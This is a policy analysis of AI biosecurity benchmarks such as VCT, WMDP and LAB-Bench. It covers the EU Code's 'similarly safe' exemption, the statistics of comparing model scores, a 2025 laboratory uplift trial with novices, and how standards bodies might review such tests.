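2. It scores no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on any relevant benchmark that is quick to run and at least state of the art.
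3. No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and the company has no other reason to expect one.

The company may disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially increase the risk. It must allow for uncertainty, including measurement error, by adding "a sufficiently wide safety margin".

A model that qualifies relieves its provider of these duties:

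| Provision | Duty that no longer applies |
|---|---|
| Appendix 3.5 | Having independent outsiders evaluate the model for that risk |
| Measure 3.5 | Giving independent outsiders free access for testing after release |
| Measure 7.6 | Updating the report on a leading model every six months, if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Measure 10.2 | Publishing a summary of the report on the model |

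The company must still run its own evaluations, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies. But the relief is substantial, because three of the four duties concern what people outside both the company and the AI Office can test or read. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included a section on the rule in a sample safety framework that anyone can use.

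Such a rule makes sense because companies release many small variants of their models, and testing each one from scratch would occupy scarce specialists who could be examining a more capable model. The second draft already let companies rely on what they knew about similar models, but only if most AI safety researchers would expect the risk to be very similar. Companies in doubt could ask the AI Office. The final rule replaces the researchers' expected opinion with benchmark scores and the two other conditions.

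The Code's reasoning resembles NIST's proxy model comparison, but NIST's version is stricter in some respects. NIST starts from a model that has been through a laboratory study and requires the new model to score significantly lower. Under the Code, an equal score is enough, and a reference model can qualify partly because it was on sale by July 2025. But the Code is stricter in requiring the company to compare all relevant scores and look for other differences.

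For example, OpenAI could propose o3 as the reference for a later model. o3 was on the market in time, and OpenAI knows its own model. The remaining condition is that there are no reasonable grounds to think o3's biological risk is unacceptable. Someone might cite o3's strong VCT results as such grounds, and OpenAI could reply that answering questions is not the same as enabling an attack. VCT could therefore be used both to argue that the later model is "similarly safe" and to cast doubt on o3 itself.

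It is also unclear whether a model that qualifies under the rule can become the reference for the next one. If it can, a company could release a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, and the total increase in capability might be large. One passage counts against this reading. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the "previously exempted" parts of the full assessment. This implies that a model with exemptions has not completed the full assessment, and a newer model must complete it to serve as a reference.

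A company is also exempt from the Code's cybersecurity commitment if its model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The Code does not mention benchmarks here or specify whether the model must be inferior in every respect.

### When are two scores comparable?

The Code does not give a number for a "negligible" margin of error. VCT shows why one is hard to choose. Suppose a reference model scores 44 percent on 322 questions. The 95 percent margin of error is

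1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 322) ≈ 0.054

or about 5.4 percentage points. If someone tests a second model independently and it scores about the same, both results are uncertain, and the margin for the difference between them is √2 times larger, about 7.7 points.

If the new model scores 48 percent, it is 4 points ahead of the reference model on the test, but the real difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 points behind to 12 points ahead. The company could conclude that the test found no significant difference and call the models comparable. By that standard, a new model could score as high as 51 percent and still count as comparable to one that scored 44.

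This approach also favors weak tests, because a new model passes more easily when the test is worse at detecting differences. LAB-Bench has only 33 public cloning questions. With so few, the margin of error for the difference between two scores grows to about 24 points, so a model scoring 67 percent would not differ significantly from one scoring 44 percent.

A stricter company would try to show that the new model's real advantage over the old one is negligible, say below 2 points. If the old model scored 44 percent on VCT's 322 questions, the new one would have to score about 40 percent or less for the company to be 95 percent confident of this. If both models scored 44 percent, the test would need about 3,300 questions to give the same confidence, roughly ten times as many as VCT has.

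The Code requires a safety margin, which supports the stricter approach because any uncertainty then counts against the company. But the Code also allows companies to disregard minor increases in capability, and the two provisions are hard to reconcile without a number.

These figures treat the two results as independent, but a question-by-question comparison is more precise. If one model is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, the margin for the difference falls from 7.7 points to about 4.9, and if this happens on a tenth, it falls to about 3.5. A company that wants to use the rule should therefore report results question by question. It should also test both models on the same version of VCT, because SecureBio has changed the questions since launch. Repeated runs also help by averaging out random variation in a model's answers, but they do not remove the uncertainty from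 using 322 questions to represent all the problems a virologist might face.

The number of benchmarks also matters, because the new model has to score no higher on every relevant one. If two models are equally capable, the new one has about an even chance of scoring no higher on a single test, but only about a 3 percent chance of doing so on all of five unrelated tests. Read literally, the rule therefore gives a company a reason to run as few tests as possible. Whether a company could do this depends largely on how closely the AI Office examines its choice of "relevant" benchmarks.

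Saturation creates the opposite problem, because when every leading model scores close to the maximum, their scores are nearly equal even if their abilities differ. The Code's main protection against this is its requirement that benchmarks be state of the art, so it matters more that the final text no longer mentions saturation.

### The study for the Joint Research Centre

The Commission has also received advice about which benchmarks exist. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) examines how benchmarks could help decide whether a model has systemic risk under Article 51. The study is one of six that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. It draws on the third draft of the Code.

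Vanschoren does not mention WMDP, LAB-Bench or VCT. In a paragraph on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, he cites a RAND working paper on benchmarking models' biological knowledge and Anthropic's framework of AI Safety Levels. Elsewhere he lists AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 kinds of hazard, including CBRN weapons.

Only the RAND paper is about measuring what models know about biology. Anthropic's framework describes the safeguards the company applies as its models become more capable. AILuminate tests whether a model resists prompts that ask for dangerous or otherwise undesirable answers. This makes it closer to CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 than to VCT. A model could do well on AILuminate by refusing every request, even if it knew a lot about pathogens. The study has little for a reader looking for a biology test to adopt.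 Vanschoren considers safety benchmarks in general immature and limited in coverage, and wants public funding and other incentives for better ones.

His main proposal is a "dual-trigger" system, in which regulators would consider both a model's general capabilities, measured by ordinary benchmarks, and its tendency to cause particular harms, measured by safety benchmarks. He argues that high capability does not always mean high risk, and that a model less capable than the leading ones could still be dangerous. WMDP and VCT do not fit neatly into either category, because they measure capability in a specific hazardous field and do not test whether a model is inclined to misuse its knowledge or share it with someone who would.

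To limit costs, Vanschoren suggests two stages of testing. Every model would first take inexpensive tests of general capability, manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded a threshold or were meant for high-risk uses would go on to targeted tests, including those for biological weapons. This could miss one of the cases that concern him, a modest general-purpose model with unusually strong knowledge of virology. Such a model might stay below the threshold and never take a biology test unless its developer meant it for a high-risk use.

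The study is not Commission policy. According to a notice at the front, its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position, and the editors add that readers should not take its recommendations as the Commission's view or the editors'.

Vanschoren expects fixed safety benchmarks to become obsolete as models improve. He recommends a standing group of experts from several disciplines to develop and validate benchmarks, set the threshold for further testing and retire tests that no longer work. One proposal would have the authorities update capability benchmarks every six months, and he suggests extending it to safety benchmarks. The Code's chairs recommended reviews every two years, so six-monthly updates could change the tests four times between reviews.

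## Do the benchmarks support the conclusions officials draw from them?

Officials draw three conclusions from benchmark scores. In the first draft of its guidelines, NIST let developers treat a low score as a sign that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. The International AI Safety Report cites high scores as evidence that models could help someone make a weapon. The EU's "similarly safe" rule and NIST's proxy model comparison both rest on the assumption that the higher-scoring of two models is more dangerous. Each conclusion depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well it measures what people say it measures. A test can be valid enough to support one of these conclusions but not another.

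The first conclusion has the best support, but few leading models still score low. A 2025 laboratory trial is evidence against a strong version of the second. Almost no direct evidence supports the third.

### What a low score shows

Like Li and colleagues, Ho and Berg find low scores on biology benchmarks reassuring but consider high ones "highly ambiguous". Companies have relied on the same logic. In an essay for METR (2026), the researcher Luca Righetti writes that companies could use the benchmarks to help rule out risks as long as models did worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the tests can seldom clearly rule out risks.

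A low score is also reassuring only if the testers brought out everything the model can do. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) presents a test in which models plan complete experiments in molecular cloning, the routine work of assembling pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a pass rate of only 27.0 percent on the protocol-development tasks. But with ten attempts at each task, it solved 36 of the 50. The single-attempt figure therefore understates what a persistent user could obtain, provided that the user can recognise the correct plan among ten. (If all the tasks had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved about 48 of them, so some are probably well beyond the model.)

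Unlearning can also lower a score, so a low WMDP result may show only that the unlearning worked on the topics in the test.

### How much the tests can still distinguish

When Ho and Berg compared the three benchmarks in June 2025, they judged VCT substantially more informative about real risk than the other two. VCT tests practical knowledge relevant to making animal pathogens, whereas LAB-Bench covers skills common to all of biology. They thought many WMDP questions resembled science-quiz questions, possibly because Li and colleagues designed the set for research on unlearning. They also found that WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated, but VCT was not.

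VCT scores have risen since then. The table shows results for OpenAI models, including one from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*:

| Who took the test | When | VCT score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists with internet access | By April 2025 | About 22 |
| o3 | By April 2025 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | About 54 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Late 2026 | About 61 |

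The best models score 61 percent on VCT, which leaves room to improve, but the comparison with experts is saturated. SecureBio reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every virologist who had taken the test and that GPT-5.5 was the second. Any better model will also outscore them all, so the leading models can still be separated by their raw scores but no longer by the share of experts they beat, the measure the International AI Safety Report used for o3.

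A high score could also come from test-taking tricks, such as guessing which statements in a list sound like correct answers. SecureBio has written a second version, VCT-v2, that is more resistant to such tricks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on that version too, which suggests that tricks explain little of its result.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND (2026) examined saturation task by task in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* to learn what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities. They combined item response theory, the method behind CAISI's ratings, with a scheme for interpreting the tasks. They found that many tasks are no longer informative, but a harder group still separates the models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

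The method shows why easy questions stop being informative. A fuller version of CAISI's formula gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*a*(*θ* − *δ*))

where *θ* and *δ* again stand for ability and difficulty, and *a* is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose that *a* is 1 and that two models differ in ability by one unit. On a question that the weaker model has an even chance of answering, the stronger model has a 73 percent chance. On an easy question that the weaker model gets right 98 percent of the time, the stronger one reaches only 99.3 percent.

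On a benchmark with 900 such easy questions and 100 hard ones, these models would score 93.2 and 96.6 percent overall. An official comparing the totals would see a gap of about 3 points, although the models differ by 23 points on the hard questions. This could matter under the EU rule, whose test is whether a new model scores higher than an old one by more than a negligible margin.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different field. The study covers 192 models and 5,255 questions from tests of whether models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones and answer truthfully. On many questions, nearly all the models passed or nearly all failed, and three fixed sets of 25 well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the three underlying traits. If the same holds in biology, a government institute could learn most of what a large benchmark would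 show from a few dozen questions, and it would have fewer questions to keep secret.

Statistics of this kind can show which questions distinguish between models, but not whether those questions matter to an attacker. Researchers can only learn that by watching people use the models.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such study so far. The nonprofit Active Site ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

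The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with safety filters off. Hong and colleagues chose these models for their scores on VCT and on tests of laboratory protocols and cloning. The trial therefore comes close to directly checking what high scores on such tests mean for novices.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They measured small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured RNA. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group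 had produced them.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (*P* = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (*P* = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

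AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, but it seemed to help with parts of the work. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked. The last row of the table comes from a statistical model they fitted after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned outcomes.

The main result is imprecise because the trial had only nine successes in total. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* warns that one or two lucky participants could have changed that result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about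 12 percent.

The results still surprised most people who had tried to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Hong and colleagues report the forecasts as 12 percent success without AI and 27 percent with it. Only four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, about 5 percent, which is far below the forecast. But the ratio between the two forecast rates, about 2.3, lies inside the trial's interval. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but the trial doesn't settle how much AI multiplies a novice's chances.

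The absolute numbers matter more to an official worried about how many people could make a weapon, and for mid-2025 models they are fairly reassuring. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, reports that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat. The International AI Safety Report's statement that AI may offer "substantially more" help with weapons than the internet alone needed larger studies to confirm it. This trial was larger and did not find a substantial effect, at least for novices doing a harmless task.

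The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, as did one other funder. AI companies benefit from a finding of little uplift. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. The trial's advance registration and blind assessment also make a biased result less likely.

### Where the help was lost

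A model can outscore virologists on questions about laboratory problems and still be little help to a beginner facing one. Experts wrote the VCT and LAB-Bench questions with the right technical terms and relevant facts. Hong and colleagues note that novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In their trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although most VCT questions include one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than to learn from text.

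Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight biology benchmarks to complete on a computer, with no laboratory work. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so even without laboratory work, novices did not get the full benefit of what the models could do.

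More was lost in the laboratory trial, and not only through clumsy hands. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the AI group's conversations and notebooks. They concentrated on a step in the cloning task that requires no manual skill, choosing which DNA fragments to join:

| Stage of the cloning task | Participants in the AI group |
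|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right fragments in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 participants who could have succeeded at the hands-on work, 12, or 41 percent, did. The rate had looked like 21 percent because the original analysis counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, but many of them had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones. The 41 percent figure may overstate the hands-on success rate of novices in general, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. SecureBio also has an interest in the result because it builds and licenses benchmarks. But the counts come from participants' own notebooks, and they show that many attempts would have failed even with perfect technique.

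The models often gave wrong advice at this step, although they scored well on benchmarks of similar problems. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do. A benchmark could measure this weakness if novices wrote some of its questions.

Help with one core task also has a limited effect, because the work requires all three. If success at each task is independent, the chance of completing all three is the product of the individual chances. Raising success at cell culture by a quarter, as in the trial, would raise the overall rate only from 6.6 to about 8.2 percent. The same relative increase in all three would nearly double the overall rate, because 1.25³ is about 1.95.

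The newest models still have trouble putting the parts together. GPT-6 Astra scored about 58 percent on VCT, far above the virologists, yet barely a quarter of its attempts at protocol development in *BenchBench-Cloning* passed. Few of the errors came from missing knowledge, and most were ones an experienced molecular biologist would routinely catch, so a plan that is useless to a beginner could still help a trained person. The trial's result therefore can't be assumed to apply to trained attackers, whom the EU Code also covers. Righetti expects studies of experts to be much harder to run.

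Working scientists seem to have a milder version of the novices' problem. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. This may be partly because experimental results are messy. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that tests built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. OpenAI's alternative has 100 tasks that use raw experimental data.

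### Is tacit knowledge a false comfort?

Brent and McKelvey (2025) make nearly the opposite criticism in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge. They say that someone who assumes an attacker needs such knowledge may dismiss a model's written instructions as harmless, which creates "a false sense of security".

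The paper supports this with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and with past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. It uses these examples to identify elements of a successful technical project that a model can describe in words. The researchers then questioned three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. According to the paper, the models gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

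If they are right, even a low score may not show that a model is safe, because one of these models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored well below experts on LAB-Bench's protocol and cloning questions.

The laboratory trial is the best evidence against Brent and McKelvey's claim about the models. Brent and McKelvey knew what to ask and could judge the answers. The novices in the trial used newer models and mostly failed at a harmless version of the work, often after receiving wrong advice. The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can succeed at difficult chemistry, but it doesn't show how many others would fail, and it didn't involve virology.

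However, the trial partly supports them on tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. The reanalysis also traces many cloning failures to bad advice, which better models can correct. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Ho and Berg add that expert virologists do not seem to consider physical skill a much bigger obstacle than the others.

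A trial could underestimate or overestimate the danger of a real attack. Ho and Berg note that attackers might have more time and motivation than volunteers, which would lead a trial to underestimate the danger. But Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build without attracting attention.

On this evidence, Brent and McKelvey are more convincing about tacit knowledge than about the models of 2024. Their criticism applies more to people who explain away VCT's results than to VCT itself. VCT tests the part of practical know-how that experts can put into words, and models do very well on it. Brent and McKelvey want new benchmarks that cover all the key elements of a successful project. Such benchmarks would test whether a model can plan a whole project as well as whether it knows the steps, but a written test still would not show whether a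 novice could follow the plan.

### Comparing one model with another

The trial cannot show whether a higher score means more danger, because participants in the AI group could switch freely between models. Researchers could test this directly by giving each group a different model and checking whether the group with the higher-scoring model did better.

The indirect evidence supports the idea when the gap is large. The 2026 models score higher than the 2025 models and give better advice on choosing DNA fragments. RAND's finding that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks also suggests that rising scores reflect new abilities.

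Small gaps between models' scores are much less reliable, partly because the order of the models depends on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 3 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on VCT and modestly higher on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. It scored lower on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and of rare specialist knowledge, so an official could call it more or less dangerous than its predecessor depending on which test they chose.

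Even the same test can give different results for what seems to be the same model. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 percent on World Class Bio, the test of rare knowledge. A few months later, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68 percent, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59 percent for GPT-5.5. The released version may have been better, or SecureBio may have changed how it ran the test. The difference of about six points is larger than many of the gaps between rival models. SecureBio's public dashboard reduces this problem because SecureBio runs the evaluations there in identical configurations.

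Contamination, the leak of benchmark answers into a model's training data, inflates that model's score, so on its own it cannot make a dangerous model look safe. But if the older reference model under the EU rule was trained on the answers and a new model was not, the new model could be more capable and still score no higher. Regulators therefore need to ask about leaks into both models' training data.

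Refusals create uncertainty in the other direction. If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the rest right, the share it could answer correctly lies between

*a*(1 − *r*) and *a*(1 − *r*) + *r*

GPT-5.4 refused to answer 35 percent of the questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. If it got 66 percent of the remaining questions right, its score without refusals could be anywhere from 43 to 78 percent. GPT-5.5, which refused almost nothing, scored 64.7 percent, so the test would not show which model can answer more of the questions correctly.

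Refusal rates can also change after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of a set of harmless biology prompts to about 57 percent in early November 2026. A government institute that tests public versions of models could therefore get a different ranking a month later. Refusals may also lower scores more than they hinder people. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

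Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean, while companies continue to use benchmarks for each new model in between. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million; he puts the cost of VCT at $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. He considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Comparing two models would also take more participants than Active Site recruited. A trial would need about 200 participants per model to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 10 percent success rate from a 20 percent one.

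METR's essay limits the proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. If a trial reveals a problem with a model that runs on the company's own servers, the company can strengthen the safeguards. It cannot do that for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the decision to release such a model may have to rest on benchmark scores alone.

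## Has any standards body reviewed them, and what would review involve?

If a decision to release a model can depend on benchmark scores, it matters who has checked the benchmark. Experts checked the questions in both WMDP and VCT, but the teams that built the tests organised those checks. A standards body would have let any interested party take part, answered objections and allowed appeals.

The builders' accounts do not show whether a standards committee has since examined either test. The most likely committees are ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which writes international standards on AI, and CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, its European counterpart. EU law requires European and national standards bodies to publish a work programme at least once a year, listing the subject and stage of each planned standard, so a European project on either test should appear in one of these programmes.

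Recent official documents on AI evaluation mostly concern how to test a model. They leave the choice of questions to the tester.

### The American criteria

The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) defines formal review for the US government and instructs federal agencies on using standards. Its definition of a standard includes "test methods and sampling procedures", so a benchmark could become one. To count as a voluntary consensus standard, the benchmark would have to come from a body whose process has five attributes. The last two columns below show how these attributes apply to what is known about the development of the two tests.

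| Attribute | What it requires | WMDP | VCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties can take part on equal terms, and the procedure is transparent | A team from 23 institutions built it; anyone can read the questions | SecureBio recruited the virologists and controls access to the questions |
| Balance | A broad range of parties is involved, and no single interest dominates | Universities, nonprofits and companies, led by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Two nonprofits, two academic institutions and individual virologists |
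| Due process | Published procedures, notice of meetings, time to study drafts, fair handling of disputes | At least two experts checked each question | Double-blind expert review of each question |
| Appeals | Someone impartial hears complaints about procedure | No known appeals process | No known appeals process |
| Consensus | General agreement, after fair consideration of objections | Experts agreed on the questions | Virologists agreed on the answers |

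Both tests do fairly well on quality control, which is part of due process, but worst on the attributes that give outsiders some power. For example, a virologist who thinks a VCT answer is wrong can write to SecureBio, but SecureBio then judges its own work.

The last row uses "consensus" in the Office of Management and Budget's sense, which is agreement on the standard itself among the people it affects. This is easy to confuse with the consensus recorded in VCT's answer key, which is agreement among a few virologists on how to solve a laboratory problem. For a test of biological risk, the people affected would include AI companies, public health agencies, security officials and independent scientists. They would have to agree that virology troubleshooting is the right thing to measure and that the scoring is fair.

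Academic peer review does not replace review by a standards body. A journal or conference asks a few specialists, usually once before publication, whether a paper's methods support its claims. The reviewers do not decide whether governments should use the test, and they have no duty to review it again when its questions change. A standards body writes a specification for repeated use and has to maintain it. Peer review can still be the better check on the science, since a standards committee can agree on a poor test.

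In a passage of the circular that could work in a benchmark's favour, the Office of Management and Budget expects agencies to give less scrutiny to standards for measurement or testing that are "primarily empirical in their formulation". A VCT score is empirical in the sense that anyone with the questions and the key would mark a model's answers the same way. But the view that a high score indicates danger depends on a theory of how attacks happen. That theory most needs scrutiny, and it would get less if an agency treated VCT as a neutral instrument.

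A test does not need formal review to be used officially. When no suitable consensus standard exists, a US agency may use a standard from another source.

### The European rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard more narrowly, as a voluntary technical specification that a recognised standards body has adopted for repeated use. The recognised international bodies are ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission and the International Telecommunication Union, and the European ones are CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. A specification can consist of test methods, as in the United States, but tests published by the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio would not be standards, whatever their quality, unless a recognised body adopted them.

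A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to help apply an EU law. It comes about in five steps:

1. The Commission consults experts and interested groups, then asks one or more of the three European bodies for a standard. It sets a deadline and the requirements for the content.
2. The body replies within a month whether it accepts.
3. The body drafts the standard and must encourage small firms, consumer groups, and environmental and social organisations to take part. Only representatives of the national standards bodies can vote to adopt it.
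4. The Commission and the body compare the result with the request. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. If a member state or the European Parliament objects that the standard falls short, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference.

The voting rule in the third step dates from a 2022 amendment. Companies can join the technical discussion, but only the national bodies make the final decision. For a biosecurity test, this would address part of the conflict of interest discussed earlier, since neither the organisation that sells the test nor the companies that take it could adopt it on their own.

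WMDP and VCT currently have no equivalent of the fifth step. A government that concluded VCT no longer measured anything useful could stop using it, but could not make anyone else reconsider it.

The Commission can also identify information technology specifications from outside the standards bodies as fit for public buyers to refer to, mainly so that products from different suppliers work together. The specification must come from a nonprofit membership organisation, such as a professional society or trade association, through an open process based on consensus. The European Union defines consensus here as the absence of "sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important group, which is less than unanimity. The organisation must also archive its technical decisions, respond to comments, guarantee long-term maintenance and make the specification available on reasonable terms.

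WMDP and VCT would fit the rule badly. A knowledge test does not help two products work together, and research teams built both tests, not a society acting for its members. VCT's restricted questions would be another problem, although the rule requires only that the specification be available. A public document could describe how to build and run such a test while the questions stayed private.

### NIST AI 800-2

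Neither set of rules is specific to AI. Most of the new official work on AI evaluation concerns method, and the fullest American text is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on running automated benchmarks. CAISI opened it for comment on January 30, 2026. CAISI announced the draft in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, where it wrote that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge" and warned that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

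NIST's draft has nine practices in three groups: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), an evaluator would first define the evaluation's purpose and then select benchmarks that serve it. NIST notes that a high-stakes risk assessment may focus on a model's best or worst behaviour rather than its average. A biosecurity evaluator would have to choose among these before seeing any scores.

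After the test, the evaluator would report uncertainty, consider publishing results question by question, and qualify any claims. Publishing by question would be especially useful for VCT. SecureBio could number the questions and release which ones each model got right or wrong, without releasing any text. Outsiders could then make the more precise paired comparisons needed for the EU's "similarly safe" rule.

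The draft mentions at least two security benchmarks, AgentDojo and CVE-Bench, according to the Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). The Box Commons, a small group that works on standards for AI behaviour, also objects that the draft does not deal with certification. Someone who certifies a model needs a pass mark fixed in advance, an independent tester and a secure record of who handled the test materials, while a company testing its own model can accept an ambiguous result.

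The Princeton researchers wanted more attention to reliability. In their study of 14 leading models, they ran each task five times and found that a model could succeed on one run and fail on the next under the same conditions. Two models with the same average can therefore differ a great deal, since one may always fail on the same questions while the other fails unpredictably. Unpredictable failure gives limited reassurance about misuse, because an attacker can try again.

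### The International Network's document

The draft has already influenced an international text. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, including CAISI and UK AISI. The group's earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 to look for common ground on automated testing. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the resulting agreement as reflecting many of CAISI's own efforts. The network's longer guide, *Best Practice*, followed in July 2026 and builds openly on NIST AI 800-2.

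The guide is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It recommends no benchmark, in biology or any other field, but it names two software packages that include many benchmarks, UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Under the guide, an evaluator should document five things before using a public benchmark. The table shows what someone could write today about the two tests.

| What to document | WMDP's biology questions | VCT |
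|---|---|---|
| What the test claims to measure, and how accurate the claim is | Knowledge close to what an attacker would need, in multiple-choice form | Skilled help with problems in virology experiments |
| How this relates to the evaluator's objective | Indirectly; the link to misuse depends on a threat model | More closely, but nobody does any laboratory work |
| Whether the difficulty suits the purpose | Too easy; GPT-4 was above the expert baseline in 2024 | Hard enough to separate models, but the best ones outscore every expert |
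| Quality, including the number of questions and the risk of leaks | 1,273 questions, all public, so models may have trained on them | About 300 questions under tighter control, so less risk of leaks but wider margins of error |
| Practical matters, such as cost and earlier results | Free to download | Needs SecureBio's cooperation, but has published scores since 2025 |

An evaluator who filled in this one-page form honestly would probably not choose WMDP for a leading model, so the form is useful even without a standards committee. But nobody has to approve the answers, so an evaluator could write that WMDP's difficulty is "appropriate" and use it anyway.

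The International Network's guide also leaves out two of the hardest topics, how to interpret results and how to run uplift studies. An official needs both to connect a VCT score with what a person could do in a laboratory. The guide does warn that automatic marking can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". VCT is a mild example, since selecting the correct statements from a list is easy to mark, but a stuck researcher needs someone to think of the statements.

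Two of the guide's practical rules would change how people use VCT. One concerns elicitation. If testers adjust prompts and settings on the same questions they later report, the score will be too high. As a starting point, the guide suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions for adjustment and keeping 20 to 30 percent for the final result. On a test of 322 questions, that leaves about 64 to 97. For a model scoring 44 percent, the margin of error would grow from about 5 points to between 10 and 12. (The guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester could instead tune the prompts on a different virology test.)

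The other rule is to number versions, so that anyone can trace a result to the exact test that produced it. The first number changes for a significant redesign, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for a bug fix. SecureBio's VCT-v2 already has a version number. The original VCT has gone from 322 questions to 279, so a reader who sees only "VCT" next to a score cannot tell which set was used.

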